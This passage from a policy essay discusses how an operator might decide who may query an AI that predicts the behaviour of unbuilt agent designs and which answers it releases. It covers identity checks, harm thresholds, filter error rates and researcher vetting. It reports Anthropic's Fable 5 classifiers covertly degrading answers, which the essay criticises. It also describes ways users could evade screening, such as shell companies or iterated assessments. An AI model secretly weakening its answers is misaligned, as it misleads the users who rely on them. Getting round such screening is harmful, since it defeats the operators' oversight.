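Anthropic presented its identity checks as part of an appeals process. Its privacy policy of July 2026 allowed it to ask for a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's face. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said the checks applied to a small number of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. People can therefore use the service anonymously until the company flags their account, and can then clear themselves by showing who they are. That seems sensible for a chatbot, but for a predictor, a check made only after suspicious use would come too late.

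### Programmes in biology

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* relies on institutions more than on individuals. It is open only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and they apply through their account representative. OpenAI considers how well the institution handles biosafety and security, and what it wants to do. Approved users get more detailed answers on topics that could be either useful or dangerous, but the models still refuse to help with weapons. Anthropic also runs verification programmes for the life sciences and for cybersecurity.

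This approach lets OpenAI rely on checks others have already made. A university with a biosafety committee has trained its staff, inspected its laboratories and made someone responsible for stopping dangerous experiments. Few such committees exist for AI research. A predictor's operator could require universities to set them up, with the power to approve questions and a duty to report misuse, but that would take years and exclude independent researchers in the meantime.

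Biological models that predict or propose molecules are closer to a design-predicting model than chatbots are. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules, which helps people design new molecules. In 2024 Google DeepMind first offered it only through a website. Later that year it published the code, but released the weights only to academics who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. The company was therefore selecting users by employer and purpose, as the operator of a design-predicting model would.

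The rule probably protected a drug-discovery business at least as much as it protected the public, so we can learn little from it about keeping out dangerous users. Because it tested affiliation, a university scientist who planned to found a company the following year qualified, but a company scientist studying safety did not. The rule also became much less effective within weeks, when researchers at MIT released a comparable model, Boltz-1, for anyone to download.

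### Selecting users by nationality

Governments may want a say in who passes the check. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models, within days of their release. Anthropic couldn't immediately verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models for all users, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*.

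An operator that already checked passports could have obeyed the order by excluding foreigners and kept serving everyone else. This is a practical reason to have checks in place before anyone demands them. But the checks also make such orders easier to issue, because a government has less reason to hesitate if it can exclude foreigners without shutting down the service. Techzine suggested that Anthropic's new privacy policy might be a way to bring the models back, while the company's spokesperson linked it to appeals. The policy did not cover business customers or those who connect their own software to the models, and these groups probably include agent builders.

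By October, some users believed Anthropic had suspended their accounts because of their passports. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they were suspended after identity checks. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and a handful of complaints is not enough to establish it.

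The complaint from New Zealand shows why nationality would be a poor criterion for choosing a predictor's users. A passport doesn't show where someone lives, whom they work for or what they intend to build. If Canada and Germany, which fund LawZero's work, allowed only their own citizens to use a finished predictor, a Canadian engineer at an agent company could apply, but a Brazilian safety researcher in Montreal could not. Research groups often include people from several countries, and members with access would share the answers with colleagues who lacked it. Operators may still be tempted to use nationality because it is one of the few facts about an applicant that they can check quickly.

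### What a verified identity leaves open

Even basic identity checks often fail when the people doing them have something to sell. Shell companies, which exist only on paper, can hide their owners, so international standards require the firms that set them up to identify their customers. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether the firms did so. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for help forming a company. Some of the invented customers had backgrounds that suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

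Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, and offering them extra money to ignore the rules made them less likely to ask for documents. Many firms never replied, and some of them may have been turning away a suspicious customer, so the percentages probably overstate how easy it was to find a willing firm.

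Customers could also try several firms until one doesn't ask for proper identification. If firms don't ask for it in 48% of replies, and the replies are independent, a customer who gets replies from three firms has an 86% chance that at least one won't ask. Customers couldn't do this if a single operator provided the only point of access, but they could again if that operator sold access through cloud companies and other resellers, each with its own sales targets. OpenAI warned in April of a similar difficulty in its cyber programme, saying it may be less able to see directly who is using its models, and for what purpose, when customers reach them through another company's platform.

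An agent builder could also use a shell company to pass the employer check. An engineer could register a non-profit with "agent safety" in its name, appoint a real director and apply on its behalf, all with genuine documents. To detect this, the operator would have to find out who funds the organisation, what it has published and where its staff worked before, which would cost far more than $2. These checks would also count against new safety groups, which have no record either.

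Verified identities are still useful after people have been given access. A user the operator has expelled can't return the next day under another name. Limits on the number of questions apply to a person instead of an email address, and it becomes harder to open hundreds of fraudulent accounts to copy the model. Wybitul expects the cheaper identity checks to help mainly by leaving a trail for investigators and deterring people who know they could be found.

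But checking identities deters misuse only if misuse carries a penalty. Someone who uses OpenAI's models to break into a company's network commits a crime, and police can use a verified name to find them. An engineer who uses a predictor's answer to build a more capable agent is, in most places, acting lawfully. The operator could make users sign a promise not to use answers this way, much as OpenAI requires legal attestations, and could sue those who break it. It would then have to prove that the engineer repaired D because of the predictor's explanation and hadn't thought of the repair independently.

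OpenAI tells organisations in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work together with its other safeguards. The checks would miss more with a predictor, because even users who answer truthfully can pass on what they learn. The safety researcher at the agent company has a valid passport, a real employer and an honest purpose, but engineers at the same company will read the researcher's memo.

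## Deciding which questions are answered

Identity checks show the operator who is asking and roughly why. The operator then screens queries to decide what each person may learn about design D. Nobody has screened questions for a design-predicting model. The closest evidence is a rule that Bengio and colleagues wrote for the unbuilt Scientist AI, and a filter that Anthropic put on a language model in June 2026 to withhold help with AI development.

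### The harm-threshold rule

The harm threshold that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 for the actions of other AI systems can also apply to the predictor's own answers. A second copy of the predictor then makes the estimate. It judges what would follow if people saw the answer but doesn't alter the answer. For the question "Would design D deceive its overseers?", the procedure might run like this:

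1. The first copy computes the answer, 4%, and explains that D loses track of its plans after a few hours.
2. The second copy considers several readings of the operator's rule. "Do not help anyone build more capable agents" might forbid only instructions, or it might forbid any fact that shows a builder what to repair.
3. The second copy estimates the probability that the answer breaks at least one plausible reading.
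4. The operator's software compares this estimate with the threshold, then releases the answer, withholds it or passes it to a person.

The second copy has to read the answer because no one can tell from the question what the explanation will reveal. The explanation breaks the rule on the broad reading in step 2, since it names the fault an agent builder would need to fix. Most explanations of why an agent fails would break it too. If an operator withheld everything that might break any plausible reading of its rule, it would release little besides numbers.

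Bengio and colleagues want a stricter threshold when the estimate is uncertain. If the predictor estimates a 1.5% chance of harm, with a margin of error from 0.5% to 4%, an operator with a 2% threshold should probably withhold the answer. They would also reject questions whose premises are contradictory or almost certainly false, because the predictor's answer is then undefined or unstable. This rule could wrongly exclude questions about new AI designs, since the premise "someone runs a system with specification D" may look very improbable just because D is new. People most need forecasts for new designs.

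In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues turned the rule into a comparison between releasing an answer and withholding it. They measure the difference in log-odds:

increase = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

The predictor estimates the probability of the harmful event if the operator releases the answer (p₁) and if the operator withholds it (p₀). If the increase from p₀ to p₁ reaches a limit, α, the system returns "no prediction" instead of a number.

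Suppose the threshold α is 0.3. The system withholds an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 1.5%, because the log-odds of harm rise by 0.41. It releases an answer that raises the chance from 30% to 35%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.23, even though the chance rises by ten times as many percentage points.

How the operator defines the harmful event matters for a predictor because many people are already trying to build capable agents. If the event is "somebody builds an agent that can work unsupervised for a month", it may be likely whatever the operator does. One answer would then hardly change its probability, and the rule would release nearly everything. If the event is "this user builds such an agent from D", the same answer could raise the probability from almost nothing to 50%, and the rule would withhold it. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of event to people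 and describe it as a very difficult normative question.

They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, but note that the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding carries its own risks. Withholding is risky when the engineer asks whether D would deceive its overseers, because the engineer may build D even without an answer.

### The same question from three people

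The chance of harm depends on what the asker does next, which the operator can rarely tell from the question. For example, someone might ask, "Which change to D would make it succeed at month-long tasks?" Suppose that a repaired D would have a 10% chance of causing serious harm if someone built it, and that the operator withholds any answer with more than a 2% chance of harm. The figures in this table are illustrative.

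| Who asks | Chance that the answer leads to a repaired D | Chance of harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher | 1% | 0.1% | Release |
| Safety researcher at an agent company | 30% | 3% | Withhold |
| Engineer who builds agents | 90% | 9% | Withhold |

If the operator doesn't know who is asking, it can only use the average chance of harm across everyone who sends the question, so a decision that is correct given the text can be wrong for some senders. When 80% of senders are university researchers and the other two groups make up 10% each, the average is 1.28%, and the operator would release the answer to everyone, including the engineers. When the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, the average is 2.46%, and the operator would refuse everyone, including the university researchers.

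The 2026 formula can take the asker into account because it conditions both probabilities on a context that the surrounding software supplies. This context is typically the background to the question and sometimes includes earlier questions. The operator could add what it has verified about the user, but it shouldn't rely on what users write about themselves. A Scientist AI would have some protection against false statements of this kind, because its designers want it to record "I am a safety researcher" as a claim someone made.

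To decide whether to tell the university researcher about D, the predictor would therefore also have to forecast the behaviour of the researcher and of the colleagues, students and future employers who might hear the answer. A predictor that predicts AI designs well may have very little information about this person. The estimate of harm would then be uncertain, and the stricter threshold for uncertain estimates would make the operator more likely to refuse.

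### Three kinds of written rule

An operator may prefer written rules that users can read and contest to a probability that software computes for each question. Written rules also have limits, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves some of them mathematically.

The proof concerns a model that can produce any text. A filter on it can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some program can always determine whether a text breaks the rule. Such a program exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for idealised rules about effects, such as what a reader would end up doing by following the text exactly. For those rules, any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many harmless texts. Amer and colleagues stress that this sets no minimum for the average error rate, so a filter may still be accurate enough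 in ordinary use.

"Never release an answer that would help someone build a better agent" is a rule about effects. The operator could avoid the theorem's limits by narrowing what the predictor may output. If it can return only whole percentages from 0 to 100, there are 101 possible answers, and a program can enforce any rule about them exactly. Amer and colleagues point out that a rule can be enforced exactly and still be inadequate. An agent builder can still learn something from a score of 4% for one variant of D and 9% for another.

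The most familiar kind of rule is a list of forbidden topics, which works when the dangerous topics are a small part of what people ask about, such as pathogens for a chatbot. But everyone who uses a predictor asks about AI designs, so a ban on "agent design" would block every question. A ban on "weapons" would block almost none of the questions that worry the operator.

Banning narrower topics doesn't help much. If the operator banned "long-term planning in agents", the software would refuse the question about month-long tasks, whoever asked it. It would still accept the question about deception, but would have to leave out the explanation, because D's honesty depends on its poor long-term planning. The researcher and the engineer also use the same vocabulary and attach the same specification, so the software has little other basis for deciding which questions to answer.

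With a list of permitted question types, the operator refuses everything it hasn't approved in advance. It might offer a menu of statements about a submitted design, such as "this system deceives its overseers", "this system resists being shut down" and "this system copies itself to other machines". All three users could ask about deception, and none could ask about month-long tasks. If the operator leaves something off this list, someone usually misses a useful answer, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden topics lets a dangerous answer out. But research often depends on questions that nobody foresaw. A researcher who suspects that D behaves well only while it believes someone is watching would have to wait for the operator to add that statement to the menu.

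Under an assess-only rule, the predictor may estimate how a submitted design would behave, but it may not propose a design or a change to one. This rule suits the Scientist AI's format of paired questions and answers. The question "Which change to design D would make it succeed?" doesn't fit that format until somebody supplies a change to evaluate. The operator may be able to enforce part of the rule by leaving out the component that would suggest designs. Bengio and colleagues would train a separate generator to suggest scientific experiments, because nobody can list all possible experiments, and suggesting designs would presumably require a similar generator.

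| Rule | "Would design D deceive its overseers?" | "Which change to D would make it succeed at month-long tasks?" |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden topics, with long-term planning on the list | Answer, but cut the explanation | Refuse |
| Permitted question types, limited to safety failures | Answer with a probability | Refuse |
| Assess-only | Answer | Refuse, but answer "Would D succeed if it kept written notes?" |

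The last cell shows the main weakness of the assess-only rule. The engineer can think of a change, add it to D and submit the result, and enough such assessments amount to a search for better designs. The engineer still has to come up with the ideas, which would hold back a beginner much more than a company with a hundred engineers and a long list of ideas to test.

Explanations are another weakness, because an assessment that gives a reason for a design's failure can amount to a proposal. For example, "D fails because it loses track of its plans" amounts to a proposal to improve D's memory.

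The rule would also forbid some of the work that Bengio and colleagues want a Scientist AI to do. The predictor could help establish whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible, but it could not help design one. If it found a dangerous edge case in a company's agent, it could flag the problem but not suggest a modification that would make the agent safe.

For users without special permission, the best of these options is probably to let them choose from a short menu of safety failures and get numerical answers, because the operator can enforce this rule and predict what information it will release. The assess-only rule seems better suited to vetted users, who need to ask things the menu doesn't cover. Wybitul's scheme, which ties credentials to categories of content, could connect the two levels. None of these rules lets the university researcher ask directly which change would make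 D succeed at month-long tasks.

### Anthropic's limits on help with AI development

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its restricted model Mythos 5. Both have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers, separate software that checks for requests on sensitive subjects. One set checks for attempts to accelerate frontier AI development. This screening is the closest anyone has come to what the operator of a predictor would have to do, though Fable 5 helps write and repair code and doesn't forecast how an unbuilt agent would behave.

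Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, explains the purpose. The company worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how severe the danger was. It was particularly concerned about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but those terms do little to stop the customers most willing to break them.

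The card gives three examples of what the classifiers target:

- pretraining pipelines, which prepare and feed in the huge quantities of text for a model's first stage of training
- distributed training infrastructure, which divides the training of one model among thousands of chips
- the design of machine-learning accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing

Anthropic described these targets as narrow and expected them not to affect the vast majority of AI research. All three are about producing large models. Questions about whether an agent would lie, or why it loses track of its plans, fall outside them, so Fable 5's filter would probably have allowed both running questions about D.

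In the first version, users could not see this safeguard at work. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording. Fable 5 openly handed sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, but it would keep answering those about AI development itself, less well. Anthropic listed several ways to weaken its answers, including changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activations and training small additions to the model. It estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

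Researchers found the passage within hours, on page 13 of a 319-page document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that few users would notice a difference, but argued that those few included people outside the big laboratories who help the public understand AI, and that safety depends on these people. He considered the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity legitimate, if frustrating, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used the same method for AI research.

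Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that "secret sabotage" strengthened the case of people who see AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's lead would grow.

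Howard proposed the reverse, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said the laboratory with the best model should promise not to use it for frontier AI, and everyone else should have access. He thought the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, but a rival could use the model to overtake the leader and advance the frontier. His complaint about unequal access is stronger, and it applies to any organization that both operates a predictor and builds agents.

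On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, its previous leading public model. The apps now show users a notice naming the model that handled the request. Programs that connect directly to Fable 5 receive a refusal that includes the category of reason, unless their developers have set up fallback to a weaker model. Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it didn't fully restore his trust.

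Anthropic kept the restriction itself, but defended it with more emphasis on national security than the card had. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, a spokesperson said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards keep adversaries from using Claude to catch up. The company added that most programming and machine-learning work was unaffected.

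These reasons imply different rules. A filter meant to slow AI development overall should stop American laboratories as well as Chinese ones, while one meant to protect an American lead should let many American laboratories through. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that critics suspected a third aim, to keep Anthropic's models from helping its competitors. A filter on pretraining pipelines would serve all three aims, so nobody can infer the motive from the filter. The operator of a predictor would face the same suspicion, and could reduce it by stating which harmful event its rule is meant to prevent and letting outsiders check its refusals against that statement.

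At least one later model has the safeguard. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, passes flagged requests to the less capable Opus 5, according to the Russian news site iXBT's *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM* (2026). If users turn off this automatic switch, Opus 5.5 blocks the request instead. Opus 5 has no such restriction, so Anthropic withholds only Opus 5.5's additional ability. A predictor's operator could similarly let an older, less accurate predictor answer the question about month-long tasks.

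In November 2026 a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology complained that the safeguard had disrupted ordinary research, iXBT reported in *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения*. He said he had used an open model to generate training examples and Claude to send out the jobs and analyse the results. By his account, Anthropic's system moved him from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, ended his sessions and blocked him when he tried to fine-tune models.

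This is one person's account, and Anthropic had not commented publicly, so nobody outside the company can tell what triggered the restrictions. Its separate filter against distillation might have been responsible, since he was generating data to train another model. If the filter on AI development did block him, it blocks much more than the narrow targets Anthropic described in June, because fine-tuning existing models is routine in university research.

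### Hidden and visible refusals

Hiding Fable 5's safeguard had one practical advantage. Visible refusals give people who want to evade a filter some information about what it blocks, so a company that hides its interventions can make the filter narrower and disturb fewer honest users. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers, and published no new estimate to replace the 0.03%.

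Hidden interventions would do much more damage in a predictor than in a model like Fable 5. A programmer who gets poor code from Fable 5 can run it and see that it fails. The university researcher cannot test a forecast about D, because nobody has built D. If the predictor's forecast is 30% and the operator secretly releases 4%, the researcher may tell others that D is fairly safe. Even if the operator altered only three answers in every 10,000, no user could know which three, and the altered answers would concern the most capable designs, where a mistake would do the most harm.

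Secretly altered answers would also defeat the purpose of an honest predictor. Under the 2026 rule, the system either releases the predictor's number or openly returns "no prediction", never a deliberately worse number. An operator can mark an answer as incomplete, for example "4%, explanation withheld", so that the researcher knows to look for the explanation elsewhere. If a weaker predictor supplied the answer, the operator should say so, since the researcher might otherwise mistake a difference between two predictors for a difference between two designs.

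### How often the filter would be wrong

Even a good filter can be wrong about most of the queries it flags if the queries it is meant to catch are rare. The table compares a large chatbot with a small predictor. A "builder query" is one from somebody who would use the answer to make agents more capable. The numbers are illustrative and assume that the filter on each system catches 90% of builder queries.

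| | Chatbot | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Builder queries | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms among honest queries | 0.1% | 5% |
| Correct flags | 9 | 45 |
| False flags | about 1,000 | about 48 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 49% |

The last row comes from a standard formula, in which b is the share of builder queries, d the share of them that the filter catches, and f the share of honest queries that it flags by mistake:

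share of correct flags = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The chatbot's filter refuses only one honest query in a thousand, but honest queries outnumber builder queries by 100,000 to one, so more than 99% of its flags are wrong. Builder queries make up a much larger share of the predictor's traffic, so about half of its flags are right. But the predictor refuses one honest query in twenty, 50 times the chatbot's rate.

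The higher rate of false alarms is an assumption, but it is reasonable because all the predictor's questions concern AI designs. A chatbot's filter can learn that questions about cooking and tax returns are harmless, but an honest user's question to the predictor may match a builder's word for word. The operator could reduce false alarms by flagging only the most suspicious queries, but it would then miss more builders. If the filter could keep false alarms at 0.1% and still catch 90% of builder queries, about 98% of the predictor's flags would be correct. Tuning the filter can't achieve this if the text of the queries doesn't contain the facts that distinguish builders from honest users.

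At a false alarm rate of 5%, a researcher who asks 100 honest questions about D should expect about five refusals. If the errors were independent, the chance of no refusals would be less than 1%. But the errors would probably cluster on questions about capable designs, so a researcher who studies long-running agents might have a third of their questions refused, while a colleague who studies simple agents has none refused.

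When deciding whether to refuse flagged queries, an operator has to weigh the harm of answering a builder against the harm of refusing honest users. With the chatbot, there are about 111 honest flagged queries for every one from a builder, so refusing them all makes sense only if answering one builder does more harm than refusing 111 honest people. That may be true when the people refused still get an answer from Opus 4.8. With the predictor, the ratio is roughly one to one, so the operator should refuse if answering a builder does more harm than refusing an honest researcher. But a refusal may do more harm here, because it could leave a dangerous design unexamined.

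Human review would take much less time for the predictor than for the chatbot. At 20 minutes a flag, reviewers would spend about 336 hours on the chatbot's flags to find nine builder queries, but only about 31 hours on the predictor's flags to find 45. The filter would still miss five builder queries to the predictor, even if builders didn't try to hide what they were doing. In Anthropic's tests, the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 were extremely difficult but not impossible to break, so an operator should expect some determined users to get through.

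Fable 5's first months show how hard it is to choose an error rate in advance. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that it had prioritized coverage over precision to launch sooner. The day after the release, a reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Fable 5 answered the same question a day later.

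In July, after the suspension that followed the American export order, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a stricter classifier, which it admitted would flag harmless requests more often, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In August it cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic could make such corrections because it had many users and could see which requests its classifiers had stopped. A predictor with 1,000 queries would give its operators fewer than 100 flags to learn from, and before they learned anything they would have released some answers they couldn't take back.

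Amer and colleagues recommend that whoever writes a rule state which errors it tolerates and at what rate, for what kind of use and against what kind of adversary, and name the people who review mistakes. A predictor's operator might commit to refusing no more than 2% of honest questions from vetted researchers, and check this by having outsiders submit questions they know to be honest. The operator would find it much harder to measure how often it answers questions it should refuse, because a builder who has received a useful answer has no reason to report it.

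The operator can also make each mistake less serious by having more options than answering or refusing. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for guardrails on high-impact AI systems, has five possible responses: a normal answer, a limited safe answer, a refusal that points the user elsewhere, an internal review, and an incident procedure that requires outside authorisation. For the question about deception, the limited answer could give the 4% figure without the explanation. The researcher could then ask for a review to get the rest.

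SAGE's risk scores describe a request's content and context and deliberately don't label the sender. That protects users from being profiled, and it may be enough when a request is dangerous no matter who sends it. But if the university and the engineer sent identical questions about D, a reviewer would have no grounds in the text for treating the two questions differently.

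## Separating safety researchers from agent builders

The operator has to tell safety researchers from agent builders before it answers a question about design D, because the wording of the question doesn't show who sent it. It also has to keep the groups apart afterwards, because a researcher who joins an agent company, or talks informally with someone there, can pass on what they learned from the predictor.

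The operator could separate safety researchers from agent builders by employer, project, past record or promises about future work. The hardest case is a safety researcher whose company sells agents, because the company's engineers read the researcher's memos.

### Employer

A rule barring anyone who works for an agent builder would be simple to apply, but it would exclude the company researcher. How much safety work it would exclude depends on how many safety researchers these companies employ, and counts vary widely. A 2025 tally of safety organisations lists about 620 people in full-time technical work, 90 of them (about 15%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, though people in the field thought the company figures were too low.

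Olson (2026) made her own rough estimate for Bloomberg in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Replacing the company numbers in the 2025 tally with her figure raises the share to just over 40%. But her definition of a safety job is unclear, and her count may include content moderators or policy writers.

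So an employer rule might exclude between about a seventh and about two-fifths of the field. It would exclude the people best placed to act on a warning, since the company researcher can ask for changes to D before anyone trains it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) applies an employer rule to a related problem. It obliges the largest online platforms and search engines to give data to "vetted researchers" who study the risks these services create. Under Article 40, applicants must belong to a research organisation and be independent from commercial interests. They must also disclose who funds the research, show that they need the data, protect it, and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator decides who qualifies, so platforms can't choose who studies them, and it can end the access of researchers who no longer meet the conditions.

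The Act's definition of a research organisation comes from EU copyright law. It excludes a body if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results. This would exclude an institute that an agent company set up to query the predictor on its behalf.

The company researcher fails this test on both affiliation and commercial independence. The university researcher probably passes, even with money from an agent company, because the Act requires applicants to disclose their funding but sets no limit on how much can come from companies. This would matter in AI safety, where companies pay for outside research. OpenAI, for example, announced $10 million in grants for such work in December 2023. The operator would have to set its own limit, and a strict one would exclude some university groups as well as the companies.

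The duty to publish would cause more trouble. The purpose of the EU scheme is to inform the public, through published research, about what the platforms do. But a published paper on why D loses track of its plans would be available to every agent builder. An operator that copied the test would have to review papers before publication or drop the duty to publish, and either change would make it harder for outsiders to check the research.

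### Project

A rule based on the project would admit the company researcher, since finding out whether D deceives people is safety work by almost any definition. Bucknall and Trager recommend deeper access for "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects". The operator would still have to decide what counts as relevant, and a project that starts out relevant can produce findings about something else.

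Conjecture is a London company that began as a laboratory for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* treats it as certain that some employees will come across ways to make AI more capable while looking for ways to make it safe. The company therefore marks every internal project as secret, private or public. Staff may share secret projects only with selected individuals and private ones only with selected groups.

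An operator could attach permissions to projects in the same way. The company researcher would get an account for studying deception in design D, which would not work for other designs and would close when the study ended. This would at least stop someone from using one respectable project to query the predictor about every kind of agent.

It would not deal with the memo. The project is legitimate, the memo is its normal result, and the explanation of D's 4% describes the fault that the engineers want to fix. The operator could demand a list of everyone who will read the results and treat the most commercially minded reader as the real applicant. The company researcher's project would then count as an engineering project, even though a safety researcher applied. That seems harsh, but the results would reach the engineers.

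### Past record

A record of published safety research takes years to build, so it is much harder to fake than a statement of purpose. But it only shows what someone cared about when they did the research, and they may have since changed their mind.

In April 2025 three researchers from Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded a company called Mechanize. They announced that it aimed to fully automate work, and that it would start by building simulated workplaces in which AI companies could train and test agents. Epoch AI is a non-profit that studies trends in AI, and many safety researchers rely on its figures. Its work is closer to forecasting than to safety research, but forecasters of AI progress would be obvious candidates for access to a predictor. Anyone checking the founders' records in March 2025 would have found little reason to refuse them.

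People and organisations have also moved the other way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest safety organisations, was founded in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon. One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem. An operator that judged applicants by their past record would have refused MIRI just as it became a safety organisation.

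Many safety researchers don't clearly cross from safety work to agent building, because they move between companies that do both. Fortune (2025) reports that Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Evan Hubinger, who published on alignment at MIRI, later joined Anthropic as a safety researcher. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. A reputation for safety can also help an agent builder recruit. According to Fortune, Anthropic's commitment to safety has attracted some top engineers, and the magazine lists Niki Parmar, a former Google researcher, among those who moved there. She co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

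These well-known cases show only that people move in both directions. Nobody seems to have measured how many safety researchers start building agents in a given year, which is the number an operator would most want.

Six papers on deceptive agents would be a reason to say yes to the company researcher, while three earlier years spent improving agents' memory would be a reason to say no. Yet that experience would help the researcher judge whether the predictor has explained D's failure correctly.

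### Promises about future work

The operator might instead ask users to promise not to build agents for a set period after they last receive an answer. AI companies already use similar cooling-off periods to protect themselves from rivals. Fortune reports that Google DeepMind enforces non-compete clauses of six to 12 months against some researchers.

How long a cooling-off period should last depends on how quickly an answer goes out of date. Suppose that an answer loses half its value to an agent builder every h months. After a period of t months, the remaining share of its value is:

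value left = 2^(−t / h)

If h is six months, a 12-month cooling-off period leaves 25% of the value. If h is two years, it leaves 71%. Knowing that D loses track of its plans will probably stop being useful soon, because somebody will replace D. A general explanation of why agents lose track of their plans could stay useful for many years, and no researcher would accept a cooling-off period that long.

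Such promises are hard to enforce in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. Since 2024, state law has also declared such contracts unenforceable regardless of where and when people signed them. If a researcher made the promise in Montreal and then took a job at an agent company in San Francisco, a California court would probably refuse to hold them to it. The operator could still close the researcher's account when they changed jobs, and could enforce an ordinary confidentiality agreement if it could prove the researcher had broken it.

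American patent courts can do more because they issue orders instead of relying on contracts. In a patent lawsuit, lawyers for one side often have to read the other side's technical secrets. A lawyer who also writes patent applications for the client might then unintentionally draft one that covers the rival's unreleased product. To prevent this, a court can impose a prosecution bar, which stops people who have read the secrets from working on patent applications in the same field for a certain time. ("Prosecution" here means applying for a patent.)

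The leading case is *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), from the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. The court's reasoning applies even to honest people because, as it quoted from an earlier court, it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information once learned". A party seeking the bar must show that four of its features reasonably reflect the risk. The table applies these features to the predictor by analogy.

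| Feature of the bar | Typical patent case | The company researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Information that triggers it | Unreleased technology, but usually not financial records | The explanation of why D fails, but not the 4% |
| Activities it forbids | Drafting patent applications or deciding what they should cover | Designing or training agents, or advising people who do |
| Duration | Often until a year or two after the case ends | Perhaps a year after the last explanation |
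| Subject matter | The technology in dispute | Memory and planning in agents |

This promise is much narrower than "I will not work for an agent company", so a researcher could accept it more easily. The university researcher could take a safety job at such a company during the year, as long as the job didn't involve agents' memory or planning.

The court also allowed exemptions for individual lawyers. A lawyer who only files paperwork takes no part in competitive decisions, so there is little risk that the secrets will influence them. The company researcher could hardly use this argument, because the researcher's job is to influence decisions about D. The bar permits the memo unless it covers advice, but if it does, the researcher may learn why D fails and may not tell the people who could make D safe.

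Patent lawyers also have more to lose than AI researchers. A court can punish a lawyer who ignores its order, and the lawyer may lose the licence to practise. AI researchers have no such licence, and an operator that suspected a breach could do little more than close the researcher's account and sue.

### Limiting what people may read next

Financial firms face the memo problem when they advise two competitors. They separate the teams advising each competitor with an information barrier, traditionally called a Chinese wall. David Brewer and Michael Nash turned this practice into a rule for computers in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989).

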